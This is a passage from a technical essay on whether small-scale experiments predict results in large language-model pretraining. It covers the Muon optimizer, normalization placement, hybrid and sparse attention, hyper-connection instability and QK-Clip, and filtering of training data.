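Savings in FLOPs may also overstate savings in time. Good implementations can keep Muon's extra work below 10% per step, but that depends on the system. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) compares Muon with AdamW on diffusion transformers, which are used mainly to generate images and video, with 1.3 to 15 billion parameters. Muon had the lower loss after the same number of steps at every size, but its steps took longer, so AdamW reached intermediate losses in fewer hours.

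### The experiment that is missing

There is good evidence that Muon reaches a lower pretraining loss than well-tuned AdamW in language models of up to about 1.4 billion parameters, with a speedup of 1.1 to 1.4 times. Weak baselines explain much of the speedup in many claims of 2 times or more. The speedup appears to shrink as models grow towards 1.4 billion parameters, but most of that decline probably comes from settings that did not suit the larger models, since better scaling rules and fixed weight sizes each recover much of the gain. Nobody has shown whether the speedup holds in models ten or a hundred times larger.

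A comparison at 7 billion parameters would be a good test because the forecasts differ there. The laws fitted by Wen and colleagues predict that Muon will finish with a slightly higher loss. If the gain of 1.4 found by Qiu and colleagues holds, Muon's loss should be about 0.025 lower by the Chinchilla formula, a difference several times the error that remains after careful tuning. Both optimizers would need their own search at full size, with at least three learning rates and three weight decays each, and batches as large as developers use in practice. At 20 tokens per parameter, the 18 runs would take about 10²³ FLOPs and cost around $200,000 at the prices used earlier.

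Repeating the search at 30 billion parameters would show whether the gain changes with scale, and would cost about $3.7 million, or 2% of the cost of a frontier run. Giving the best models from each optimizer the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning would then test whether the lower loss leads to a better finished model.

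## Where to put normalization layers: recovering a known answer from small runs

Much of the disagreement about optimizers came from tuning. Lourie and colleagues measured how much tuning small models need, then used a very thorough search to test whether transformers should apply normalization before or after each layer's main operation. Researchers had taken nearly three years to settle on "before". Lourie and colleagues got the same answer from models with at most 134 million parameters. This is the strongest recent evidence that small experiments can be used to choose between designs, although the team knew the answer when they started.

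### Before or after

A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers. Each sublayer, either attention or a feed-forward network, calculates a change to that list. Normalization rescales the list to a standard size. A common version divides every number by the list's root mean square and then applies a learned scale. The division turns (3, −1, 1, −3) into about (1.34, −0.45, 0.45, −1.34).

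If x is the list and F is the sublayer, the two placements are:

post-norm: new x = Norm(x + F(x))

pre-norm: new x = x + F(Norm(x))

Both add the old x to the sublayer's output. This shortcut, called a residual connection, gives the gradient a direct route back to the early layers. In post-norm, the route passes through a normalization at every sublayer. If x and F(x) both have a typical size of 1 and are unrelated, their sum has a typical size of √2, and normalization divides it by √2. A 12-layer transformer has 24 sublayers, so the gradient on the direct route shrinks by a factor of about 4,000. The gradient also flows through the sublayers, so the total gradient shrinks less, but the imbalance between early and late layers gets worse with depth.

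Pre-norm does not normalize the direct route, but this creates a different problem. Each sublayer adds to x without rescaling it, so x keeps growing. After 100 unrelated updates of size 1, x has a size of about 10, and the next update changes it by only about 10%. *SiameseNorm* (2026) describes this as diluting the deeper layers, which limits how much a pre-norm model gains from its depth.

The original 2017 transformer used post-norm and needed careful tuning. In 2018, Baevski and Auli moved the normalization to make training more stable. In 2019, Nguyen and Salazar found that pre-norm worked better in most settings, but post-norm worked better for translation between languages with plenty of training text. Ruibin Xiong and colleagues largely settled the question with a mathematical analysis, *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020). They showed that at the start of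 training, post-norm produces very large gradients near the output, while pre-norm gradients are well behaved. This explains why post-norm models need a warmup.

### How much tuning small models need

Lourie and colleagues trained a series of pre-norm models with 4 million to 268 million parameters. For each run, they drew the values of seven hyperparameters at random from wide ranges, such as 0.00001 to 0.1 for the learning rate. They tried more than 800 configurations (complete sets of hyperparameter values) at each of the four smallest sizes, and 64 at the largest.

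They then asked what a researcher with a smaller search would have found. With 4 configurations per size, the best losses showed no scaling law. With 16, they were still too noisy to fit. With 64, a law was clearly visible but extrapolated poorly, and it was accurate only with 256. This may explain why an earlier literature survey found that scaling laws from models of 100 million parameters or fewer were unreliable.

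Small models need more tuning because good configurations are rarer. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Trying four configurations therefore gives about a 28% chance of finding at least one that good at the smaller size and 73% at the larger. Reaching 73% at the smaller size takes 16 configurations.

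A second measure is the effective number of hyperparameters. Near the best configuration, the loss surface is shaped roughly like a bowl, but the bowl is almost flat in most directions, so only a few combinations of settings matter. That number fell from about two in the smaller models to one in the larger ones. If γ is the effective number and M is the number of runs that land inside the bowl, the expected gap to the best loss shrinks roughly as

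gap ∝ M^(−2/γ)

With two effective hyperparameters, 100 such runs get about as close to the best loss as 14 runs with one, if the bowl is equally deep in both cases and chance differences between runs are negligible. Small models also have smaller bowls. In the fits to fully trained models, about 8% of runs were inside the bowl at 4 million parameters and 50% at 134 million, so the comparison is closer to 1,250 runs at the smaller size against 28 at the larger. Each run at 134 million parameters takes 1,024 times as much compute, so the 1,250 small runs still take far less in total.

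Large models may still need careful tuning. A gap of 0.1 bits per character is large. If a token averages four characters, it equals nearly 0.3 in the units of loss per token used for the optimizers, while the disputes over Muon concern differences of a few hundredths. The same loss difference also takes a larger multiple of compute to make up in a large run, so as models grow, poor settings can raise the loss by less and still waste as large a share of the compute. The largest model took about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, one part in 7 million of a frontier run. Lourie and colleagues note that a different rule for scaling the settings, such as μP, might change the pattern.

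### The test

The normalization experiments used three model sizes, with scaling laws fitted to the smaller two and checked on the largest. The search also covered the number of layers, from 2 to 48, and the number of attention heads. Post-norm was harder to tune, so it got about four times as many configurations at the two smaller sizes.

| Parameters | Pre-norm configurations | Post-norm configurations | Runs for the cost of one 1-billion-parameter run |
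|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 128 | 511 | 65,536 |
| 34 million | 128 | 512 | 1,024 |
| 134 million | 128 | 128 | 64 |

The last column relies on compute growing as the square of model size, because every model was trained on the same number of tokens per parameter. Together, the 1,535 runs used about as much compute as 4.6 runs of a billion-parameter model. The extra training to lower the learning rate from eight checkpoints in each run roughly doubles the total, to about 2 × 10²¹ FLOPs, which would cost at least $4,000 at the prices used earlier.

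Before comparing the two designs, Lourie and colleagues ran four diagnostics, each testing an assumption behind the method:

- Did the search find the best settings? If it did, the best losses should follow the distribution that a noisy bowl produces. Pre-norm matched it readily, but post-norm matched it only among its very best runs.
- Will the large model be easier to tune? Good configurations became much more common for pre-norm as the models grew. For post-norm they became only slightly more common, and many runs stayed clustered at a worse loss.
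- Does loss still track ability? On several multiple-choice tests, models with the same loss had similar scores whichever design they used.
- Does each design follow a scaling law? The pre-norm law predicted the held-out size very well. The post-norm law was reasonable, but more tuning would probably have improved it.

Pre-norm then scaled better over the tested range. The uneven search makes this more convincing, since the design with fewer runs won.

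Gundlach and colleagues had already found pre-norm better in a test that tuned little besides the learning rate. But light tuning favours whichever design is easier to tune, so it can rank the designs correctly and still exaggerate the gain. The larger search helps to distinguish a design that is better from one that is only easier to tune.

The third diagnostic allows loss to stand in for ability. Lourie and colleagues also found that models with randomly chosen shapes fell on the same curve of test score against loss, even on tasks where the curve was irregular. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports a similar match between models trained on repeated text and models trained on paraphrases of it. Neither result covers training on a different kind of text, so we can use this method to compare model designs but not to choose training data.

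### Where the fitted curves diverge

The scaling laws' prediction for larger models depends on whether the two designs have the same irreducible loss. If each has its own, post-norm eventually overtakes pre-norm, at a size beyond any that Lourie and colleagues tested. If they share one, pre-norm stays ahead and its advantage grows.

The reducible part of the loss shrinks towards zero as compute grows, so at large enough compute the comparison depends only on which curve has the lower floor, or irreducible loss. Small runs are a poor guide to the floor because their losses are so far above it that a low floor with a slow decline fits about as well as a higher floor with a faster one. Laws fitted to independent samples of 128 runs at each of four sizes agreed near the data, but their estimates of the floor varied wildly.

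A forecast can be far off if the floor is wrong. In *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026), a power law with no floor predicted a loss 0.50 too low for a model with 12 billion parameters. Including a floor cut the average error on held-out models from 22% to 6% in one series and to 10% in another.

Even a known floor leaves a problem. Fitting the law then amounts to drawing a straight line through points on log-log axes, and Lourie and colleagues give a formula for how an error at one point moves the forecast. With K equally spaced sizes, an error of ε at position j changes the forecast at position t by

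ε × [1/K + 12(j − m)(t − m) / (K(K² − 1))]

where m = (K + 1)/2 is the middle position. The table applies this to four sizes, 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters, and shows what happens if one measured loss is 1% too high.

| Forecast for | Change if the 4M loss is 1% too high | Change if the 34M loss is 1% too high |
|---|---|---|
| 67 million parameters | −0.5% | +1.0% |
| 268 million parameters | −1.1% | +1.6% |
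| A run of 10²⁶ FLOPs | −4.5% | +5.0% |

With an exponent of 0.05, a 4.5% error in the reducible loss at frontier scale corresponds to about a 2.5-fold difference in compute. The errors are also unlikely to be random because, as with the 2020 rule for model size, poor tuning raises the smallest models' losses most and makes the curve look too steep. This might be why post-norm appears to do better eventually in one of the fits, though nobody has shown that this is the reason.

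Other forecasts from small runs have similar limits. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* fits a law to models with 14 and 30 million parameters and describes it as transferring cleanly to models of up to 600 million. The typical error on those larger models was about 8%. That is useful for planning but far too large to separate two designs that differ by 1%, unless their errors mostly cancel. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tested forecasts of success rates on a benchmark and found them useful only when they drew on models trained with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute.

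A shared floor is the more natural assumption here, since both designs learn from the same text and differ only in where they normalize, but the long-range answer depends on that assumption. Lourie and colleagues recommend trusting the laws near the data and weighing the diagnostics together, and they say that small-scale work "requires judgment". They choose pre-norm because it did better in the measured range and was easier to tune throughout. Those are good reasons for a developer who has to train a model now to choose pre-norm, but weaker reasons to think that post-norm would lose if somebody found a way to make it easy to tune.

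### How settled is the known answer?

People have since found several ways to make post-norm easier to train. In *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026), Chen and Wei changed its residual connection so that the gradient no longer vanishes in deep networks. Their version outperformed pre-norm at every depth they tried, from 64 to 1,024 layers, all deeper than any network in the search by Lourie and colleagues. *A Survey of Transformers* (2021) had already noted that post-norm usually outperforms pre-norm when training succeeds.

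Several recent models use neither of the two original placements. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) says that OLMo 2, Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 use Peri-LN, which normalizes both the input and the output of each sublayer. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a 400-billion-parameter model with a related design. *SpanNorm* (2026) compares placements on a 64-layer model with 5 billion parameters. Peri-LN and two mixtures of pre-norm and post-norm all did better than plain pre-norm, and the paper's own design did best. One other alternative did worse than pre-norm, but this may be partly because it was trained with pre-norm's hyperparameters.

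So the small runs recovered the field's choice between two old options. Another placement may be better, but these runs couldn't have found it because they compared only those two.

### What a blind test would need

Knowing the answer could have influenced when the researchers stopped tuning post-norm and which of the two fits they believed. A researcher without that knowledge would have had one fit favouring pre-norm at large scale and another favouring post-norm.

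A blind test would start with a change that nobody has tried in a large run. One team would tune the old and new designs in small runs, then publish which one it expects to win at a stated amount of compute, by how much, and how it chose between conflicting fits. Another team would then train both designs with that much compute, tuning each one fairly. The test should include changes that look bad in small runs, because otherwise it couldn't show whether any of them help in large ones. It should also cover more than one pair of designs, since a random guess would be right about a single pair half the time.

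No published test of this kind appears to exist, but several teams have made blind forecasts for a single recipe. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, which documents a model from this open research project, reports a forecast registered before a training run with 25 billion parameters and 10²³ FLOPs. The forecast used 300 times less compute than the run and came within 0.2% of the final loss. Percy Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, describes a similar forecast of 2.252 for a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion parameters. The model did better than predicted, which still counts as a forecasting error. Outside language, *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a law to particle-physics models and predicted, to within 0.7%, the losses of five models trained afterwards.

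Like OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4, these successes don't show that the recipe was the best one available.

The development process in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) comes closer to testing choices between designs. The developers tested every change on a ladder of models, periodically combined many of the promising ones, and trained the combination at the next size up. They adopted it as the new baseline only if the result matched the projection. This checks choices made from small runs against larger runs whose results weren't known at the time. But a combination can pass even if some of its changes do nothing or make the model worse, and changes that looked bad on the ladder are never tested at the next size.

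## Hybrid attention and hyper-connections: defects that appeared in large runs

A new design can match the old one in small runs but cause problems in a large one. The finished model may lack an ability that the usual benchmarks don't test, or training may become unstable. MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have each described such a problem. None of their accounts includes a series of runs at increasing scale that shows the problem growing, so it is often unclear how much of it was due to scale.

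### Full, linear and sliding-window attention

Standard attention, also called full attention, computes a query, a key and a value for every token, each a short list of numbers. To update a token, the model multiplies its query by the key of every earlier token to get a score for each. The softmax function turns these scores into weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values. A text of N tokens needs about N²/2 scores in each attention head (one of many copies of this operation in a layer), so doubling the length of the text quadruples the work.

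Linear attention drops the softmax. If q is the query and kⱼ and vⱼ are the key and value of token j, the output becomes

Σ (q · kⱼ) vⱼ = q · (Σ kⱼ ⊗ vⱼ)

where ⊗ means the grid of all products of two lists. The sum in brackets doesn't depend on the query, so the model can keep it as a running total and add one term per token. With lists of 128 numbers, the total has 16,384 numbers however long the text is. Like the LSTM's state, it has limited room, and it can keep the values of at most 128 tokens perfectly separate. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) notes that some forms of linear attention spread their weight too evenly to pick out one exact token, though newer versions recover part of this ability.

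In sliding-window attention, each token attends only to a fixed number of the most recent tokens. Information from earlier tokens can reach it only indirectly, through successive layers. Hybrid models use a less compute-intensive kind of attention, such as this one, in most layers and full attention in the rest.

### Why MiniMax went back to full attention

MiniMax built a hybrid of linear and full attention, MiniMax-Text-01, but later returned to full attention in every layer of its M2 model. Sun, who led M2's pretraining, explains the decision in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* Small hybrid models had matched full attention on the standard benchmarks of the time, which covered general knowledge, mathematics and long documents. At a larger scale, the hybrid was clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, where a model must find one fact before it can look for the next.

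The team then built proxy metrics for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention on them. Sun did not know whether the metrics would still track real performance in a larger model: "Who knows. We haven't run those experiments yet." *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), the company's technical report, calls the link between the metrics and real performance fragile and warns that it may also fail on new kinds of tasks. Repeatedly tuning a design to such a metric probably makes the metric even less reliable, because some of the changes that raise the score will improve nothing else.

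Sun gives other reasons for the decision. Linear attention was more sensitive to low-precision arithmetic, and its serving software was less mature. Results could also depend on the training text, so a comparison made on last month's data might reverse on this month's.

In a related experiment, MiniMax switched some layers of M2 to sliding-window attention and continued pretraining it. M2 has 230 billion parameters and uses about 10 billion per token. MiniMax reports that the trials used hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. Training M2 on a trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²² FLOPs, which costs roughly $110,000 at the prices used earlier.

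| Test | Full attention | Sliding-window hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam-style questions) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| MATH | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| Finding the most common words, 32K tokens | 99 | 99 |
| Finding the most common words, 128K tokens | 90 | 72 |
| Finding several planted items, 32K tokens | 99 | 99 |
| Finding several planted items, 128K tokens | 99 | 93 |
| Translating a rare language into English from material in the prompt | 60.0 | 45.0 |

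A developer who tested these two models only on MMLU, MATH and texts of 32,000 tokens would have called them equal. After fine-tuning, the full-attention model scored higher on several long agent tasks, including simulated telecom support (32.5 against 21.0), but the hybrid scored higher on simulated retail support (67.5 against 62.3). Some of the differences are tiny, such as a gap of 1.9 points on a set of 103 research questions, which amounts to two questions.

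Both models in the table are full-sized, so the results show how the choice of measurement affects the gap, but not how the gap changes with scale. They also concern sliding-window attention, while the earlier claim was about linear attention. For that claim, MiniMax doesn't report the small models' sizes, their scores or the size of the deficit.

Sun's team found that the attention heads that retrieve information from far back in the context formed early in pretraining, and that later training could hardly change them. Converting a model to sliding windows after these heads have formed may therefore do more damage than training with sliding windows from the start. The design of OpenAI's open gpt-oss models, which use sliding windows in some layers, surprised Sun's team.

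### How a defect can seem to appear with scale

The multi-hop deficit may have been present in the small models all along. Suppose a question takes four steps, and the hybrid is 4% less likely than full attention to get each step right. The deficit is the same at every size, but its effect on the score is not:

| | Full attention, per step | Hybrid, per step | Full attention, score | Hybrid, score | Questions needed to see the gap |
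|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 50% | 48% | 6.3% | 5.3% | about 4,900 |
| Large model | 90% | 86.4% | 65.6% | 55.7% | about 190 |

The last column gives the number of questions per model needed for the gap to be twice its standard error. A benchmark of a few hundred questions would show a difference between the large models but not between the small ones. This fits Sun's remark that the compute needed for a statistically clear result grows astronomically as tasks get harder.

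If this is what happened, testing single steps would have revealed the problem in a small model, because detecting a difference between 50% and 48% takes only about 5,000 short questions. But the team would have needed to suspect multi-hop reasoning beforehand and to have a small model that could do the single steps at all. Alternatively, the hybrid's per-step deficit may have grown with model size. The published evidence isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

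### Cheaper attention that held up

Other developers have since used attention that takes less compute in large models. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a hybrid from Moonshot AI with three linear-attention layers for every full-attention layer. The team trained it and two comparison models on the same 1.4 trillion tokens. Each model had 48 billion parameters, with 3 billion active. One comparison model used full attention, and the other was a hybrid with an older linear layer, Gated DeltaNet.

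| Test | Full attention | Kimi Linear | Gated DeltaNet hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 71.6 | 73.8 | 72.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 47.2 | 51.0 | 47.9 |
| RULER (finding and tracking information), 128K tokens | 81.3 | 84.3 | 80.5 |
| Average of eight long-text scores | 52.2 | 54.5 | 51.2 |

The older hybrid beats full attention on the short tests but loses on the long ones, the pattern MiniMax warned about. Kimi Linear beats full attention on both. Its linear layers have a separate rate of forgetting for each channel, while Gated DeltaNet has one for each head. Kimi Linear's full-attention layers also don't use rotary position encoding. With that encoding added, its long-text average falls to 51.8, slightly below full attention. So whether hybrids match full attention depends on details that would look minor in a short test.

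Moonshot later used the new linear layers in Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. K3 has 69 linear-attention layers and 24 full-attention layers, according to Kimi's model card. On its product site, Moonshot reports that K3's training efficiency is about 2.5 times that of its predecessor, K2 (Kimi, 2026). That figure doesn't isolate the gain from attention, because it also includes the effects of sparser experts, a new kind of residual connection and better data.

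MiniMax returned to attention that uses less compute than full attention in M3. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a small added network that scores blocks of 128 tokens. Each group of heads then attends to the 16 highest-scoring blocks, 2,048 tokens in all. Unlike a sliding window, this method can select blocks from anywhere in the preceding text.

They compared it with full attention in models with 109 billion parameters, 6 billion active, trained on 3 trillion tokens. The loss curves were almost indistinguishable, and the MMLU scores were 67.2 and 67.0. They also converted a full-attention model, as the M2 team had tried to do with sliding windows. After further training on long texts, the converted model scored 72.1 on RULER at 128,000 tokens, against 72.0 for full attention. On HELMET, another set of long-text tests, it scored 45.9 against 46.5. Lai and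 colleagues say a gap in long-text retrieval remains.

As expected of sparse attention, the method saves computation only on long texts. By the paper's formula, it saves no attention computation at 4,000 tokens, but reduces it by a factor of about 2 at 8,000, 6 at 32,000 and 28 at a million. Pretraining tests on short texts can therefore check that the method does no harm, but they can't show its benefit.

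DeepSeek also uses sparse attention, with an added network that scores tokens individually instead of in blocks. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next mixes linear and full attention, and *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) lists a later Qwen model and Meituan's LongCat as using sparse attention. Full attention is clearly not necessary for a competitive large model. The published comparisons are weaker evidence about the ability that worried MiniMax, because they rely largely on benchmarks, which had failed to reveal the problem before.

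### Hyper-connections

Instability is a different kind of defect, because the loss itself eventually reveals it. As described earlier, a residual connection adds each sublayer's output to the list of numbers that represents a token. Hyper-connections, proposed in 2024, replace that one list with several parallel ones, called streams. Each sublayer reads a mixture of the streams, computes its output and writes it back to all of them. The streams also exchange information at every step:

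new X = H × X + (the sublayer's output, distributed over the streams)

X holds the streams, usually four, and H is a small grid of learned mixing weights. Each sublayer still works on a list of the original length, so the extra arithmetic is small. In an early experiment at DeepSeek, the full method lowered the loss by 0.027, and the mixing by H accounted for 0.022 of that.

In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) describe a DeepSeek training run of a 27-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model with hyper-connections. After about 12,000 steps, the loss suddenly rose and the gradient became erratic at the same time.

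Xie and colleagues traced the problem to repeated multiplication. An ordinary residual connection carries an early layer's output to later layers unchanged, but hyper-connections pass it through one mixing grid after another, and nothing keeps the product of the grids near 1. They measured the largest factor by which this product could amplify a signal and found peaks of about 3,000. The same product acts on the gradient as it travels back through the layers.

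Depth makes this much worse. An average amplification of 14.3% per mixing step compounds to about 3,000 times in a network with 60 steps, but only about 14 times in one with 20.

DeepSeek's repair is to restrict H to grids of non-negative numbers in which every row and every column adds up to 1. Each new stream is then a weighted average of the old ones, so mixing can't amplify the signal. Multiplying two such grids gives another of the same kind, which makes the guarantee hold at any depth. With two streams, for example:

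| | First stream | Second stream |
|---|---|---|
| New first stream, after one step | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| New second stream, after one step | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| New first stream, after two steps | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| New second stream, after two steps | 0.42 | 0.58 |

The model produces such a grid by making all the entries positive and then rescaling the rows and columns in turn, 20 times. The result is approximate, but the largest amplification in the 27-billion-parameter model fell from about 3,000 to 1.6. The final loss was 0.021 lower than with ordinary residual connections.

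One drawback of the repair is that repeated averaging makes the streams more alike. In the example above, the difference between them shrinks to 40% of its previous size at each step. *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) describes the restriction as a limit on what the model can express and proposes a looser restriction. Using four streams also requires moving about 11 times as much data to and from memory for each residual connection, which FLOP counts don't include. After much engineering, DeepSeek reduced the total slowdown to 6.7%.

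The evidence is mixed on the common account that hyper-connections helped at small scale but failed at large scale. Despite its instability, the 27-billion-parameter model with unrestricted hyper-connections beat the ordinary one on all eight benchmarks. On MMLU it scored 63.0, compared with 59.0 for the ordinary model and 63.4 for the repaired version. Xie and colleagues show the instability only at 27 billion parameters, so their results don't establish whether it was absent in smaller models or just milder. Their comparison across 3, 9 and 27 billion parameters used the repaired version, whose advantage shrank slightly as compute grew.

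The amplification might get worse in a longer run or a deeper model. A developer could see that danger from the factor of 3,000, but would not have seen it from the 27-billion-parameter model's benchmark score.

### Exploding attention scores

Moonshot ran into another instability while scaling up from Moonlight, a smaller model it had trained with the Muon optimizer, to the trillion-parameter Kimi K2. According to Kimi's release page, exploding attention scores became a persistent problem during the scale-up and were more common with Muon than with AdamW.

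Softmax gives each token a weight proportional to e raised to its score. If one score exceeds the others by 10, its token gets more than 20,000 times the weight of any other. If the gap is in the hundreds, the head in effect copies a single token. Small changes to the scores then no longer change the output, so the gradient is almost zero and training can barely improve the scores.

The *Kimi K2* technical report (2025) describes a trial run of a model with 53 billion parameters, 9 billion of them active, in which the largest attention score passed 1,000 within 15,000 steps. The report hypothesizes that this happened because Muon's updates are equally strong in all directions, while AdamW's have a few dominant ones. Muon's updates would then be more likely to line up with a direction that is already strong in the weights and enlarge it. Scores depend on the product of the query and key weights,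 so if both grow tenfold, the scores can grow a hundredfold.

Moonshot created QK-Clip because the usual remedies didn't suit K2. Normalizing the queries and keys requires the full keys, which K2's compressed form of attention never computes when it generates text. Capping the scores lets the query and key weights keep growing. After each update, QK-Clip checks the largest score S in every head. If S is above 100, it multiplies the head's query and key weights by √(100/S). A head with a largest score of 400 has both sets of weights halved, which brings the score down to 100.

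K2 then trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. During the first 70,000 steps, 12.7% of the heads needed clipping at least once, and after that none did. Moonshot had also tested the clip on a model with 3 billion parameters, using a stricter limit of 30, and found no effect on the loss or on benchmark scores. A small model was therefore enough to show that clipping was harmless, though Moonshot doesn't report whether the attention scores in that model would have exploded without it.

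*Motif 3* later adopted QK-Clip for the same reason. It gets the largest score with almost no extra computation, from running maxima that the attention software already keeps.

However, a high score is not always a problem. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) reports scores of about 4,800 in an ordinary released model with 7 billion parameters. They occur in attention heads that put most of their weight on one fixed token, where an extreme score probably does little damage. During fine-tuning with Muon, the largest score stayed within 1% of its starting value. Growth in the score therefore seems a better warning sign than its level alone.

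### Provoking instability in small models

Two years before K2, researchers at Google DeepMind showed that some instabilities of large models can also occur in small ones. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers with AdamW at seven learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3. Without a remedy, larger models failed to train at lower learning rates than smaller models did. Raising the learning rate in a small model can therefore produce the failure that a larger model has at an ordinary learning rate.

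They reproduced two known failures this way. One was the growth of attention scores, which had earlier disrupted a vision model with 22 billion parameters. The other was a downward drift in the scores that a model gives to each possible next token. Softmax depends only on the differences between these scores, so they can all drift together, and this happened in a model with only 2.4 million parameters.

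The remedies used in large models also worked in small ones. Normalizing the queries and keys prevented the first failure and allowed a model with 1.2 billion parameters to train at a learning rate of 0.3. A small penalty on the drift prevented the second failure.

Wortsman and colleagues also found that every run whose largest attention score passed 10,000 diverged, meaning that its loss got worse instead of better. They fitted a curve to the score against model size and predicted that a model with 4.8 billion parameters would pass that level at a learning rate of 0.01. When they then trained the model, it diverged, with a score close to the one they had predicted.

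The same method also revealed an unexpected problem. AdamW adds a tiny number, usually 10⁻⁸, to the quantity it divides by, to avoid dividing by zero. Gradients shrink as models grow, and once a typical gradient is itself about 10⁻⁸, the addition cuts the step in half. In the 4.8-billion-parameter model at a high learning rate, reducing the number to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the loss. The default is harmless in small models but had begun to slow learning in this larger one, a problem that was predictable from the trend in gradient size.

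These results weaken, but don't refute, the claim that developers can discover instabilities only in large runs. The study covers failures that develop slowly, but not sudden spikes in the loss. It also started from two failures that people had already seen at scale and knew how to measure. Sun makes the related point that "discovering the real problems is often far harder than solving them," citing numerical precision errors that MiniMax encountered during reinforcement learning on an earlier model. Once the errors had appeared, the team could study their cause directly.

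Later work has mostly applied the idea to one quantity at a time, as Magakyan and colleagues did when they extrapolated the strengths of Muon's weakest directions. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) checks for exploding attention scores and finds that they don't explain its results, but it does so only for one model size and with normalized attention. *K2-Horizon* (2026) offers a broader check, with four models spanning nearly a tenfold range of sizes. Their loss curves were almost identical after rescaling because the developers had adjusted the models' hyperparameters together. A departure from the shared curve in such a family would be an early sign of trouble. The comparison took a lot of compute, though, since the models trained on 22 trillion tokens.

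Nobody appears to have published a test of this kind for hyper-connections. Wortsman and colleagues found that adding layers makes a model sensitive to the learning rate faster than adding width does, and the amplification in hyper-connections also builds up over layers. A test could therefore use a narrow transformer with many layers, train it at several learning rates, and record the amplification. With 30 layers and a width of 512, the model would have 60 mixing steps and about 94 million parameters outside the embeddings. Training it on 20 tokens per parameter would cost about $2 at the prices used earlier. But DeepSeek's trouble began only after 12,000 steps, so the runs would have to be longer than usual. At half a million tokens per step, reaching that point would take about three times as much text as 20 tokens per parameter provides.

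## Filtering training data: rankings that reverse as compute grows

Most pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and much of it is advertising, menus or gibberish, so developers filter it. A program scores each document using simple rules or a small classifier, and developers train only on the documents that pass.

A strict filter leaves little text. DCLM-Baseline, a well-known filtered dataset, keeps about 1% of Common Crawl, or 3.8 trillion tokens. By the Chinchilla rule, a model with a trillion parameters needs 20 trillion tokens, so it would need more than five passes, or epochs, through DCLM-Baseline. A small run doesn't get through the dataset even once, so it shows the benefit of better text but not the drawback of repeating it.

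### What a repeated token is worth

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, found that repeating text for up to about four epochs is nearly as good as using new text, and that returns diminish after that. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the decline more finely in models with 23 to 361 million parameters. A token in the second epoch was worth 87% to 102% of a fresh one. The average value of all repeated tokens fell to half at about

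2.7 × (D/N)^0.24 epochs

where D is the number of training tokens, counting repeats, and N the number of parameters. That is 5.5 epochs at 20 tokens per parameter and 10.6 at 300. If the formula held for a trillion parameters, far beyond the measured range, five passes over DCLM-Baseline would be worth roughly 12 trillion fresh tokens instead of 20 trillion.

They also compared each repeated run with an equally long run on fresh text. The extra loss was almost proportional to

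z = (R − 1) × N / U

where R is the number of epochs and U the number of unique tokens. In a run of fixed length, halving the unique text doubles R and halves U, so z roughly quadruples. A filter that keeps 13% of the text raises z about sixtyfold once there is heavy repetition with or without it. Because z also grows with N, a larger model suffers more from a small dataset. With the unique text fixed, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion.

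### Training on everything

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) asked in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* whether a developer with enough compute should filter its training data at all. They did not have enough compute to train on all of Common Crawl, so they filtered random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens. Scaling down both the text and the training runs let them study heavy repetition in models with only 15 million to 7 billion parameters.

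They applied five filters to the smallest sample. The last column shows how often a 10-billion-token run would repeat each dataset.

| Dataset | Share of text kept | Tokens | Epochs in a 10-billion-token run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 670 million | 15 |
| At least two common English words | 50.4% | 338 million | 30 |
| Little internal repetition | 45.3% | 304 million | 33 |
| English only | 28.2% | 189 million | 53 |
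| RefinedWeb (these three and similar rules) | 13% | 87 million | 115 |
| DCLM-Baseline (RefinedWeb plus deduplication and a quality classifier) | 2.1% | 14 million | 710 |

Losses on different training texts are not comparable, so the researchers scored every model on the same three outside collections. The unfiltered pool gave the worst results at low compute and the best at high compute. With the 15-million-parameter model, the unfiltered pool looked unlikely ever to beat any filter except the strictest. With models of 330 million parameters or more, it beat all five filters after enough training, and it did so sooner with larger models.

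The comparison might be unfair to DCLM-Baseline because it used only 14 million tokens of that dataset. Mohri and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline, more than RefinedWeb had, and the unfiltered pool still gave better results with a large enough model and enough training.

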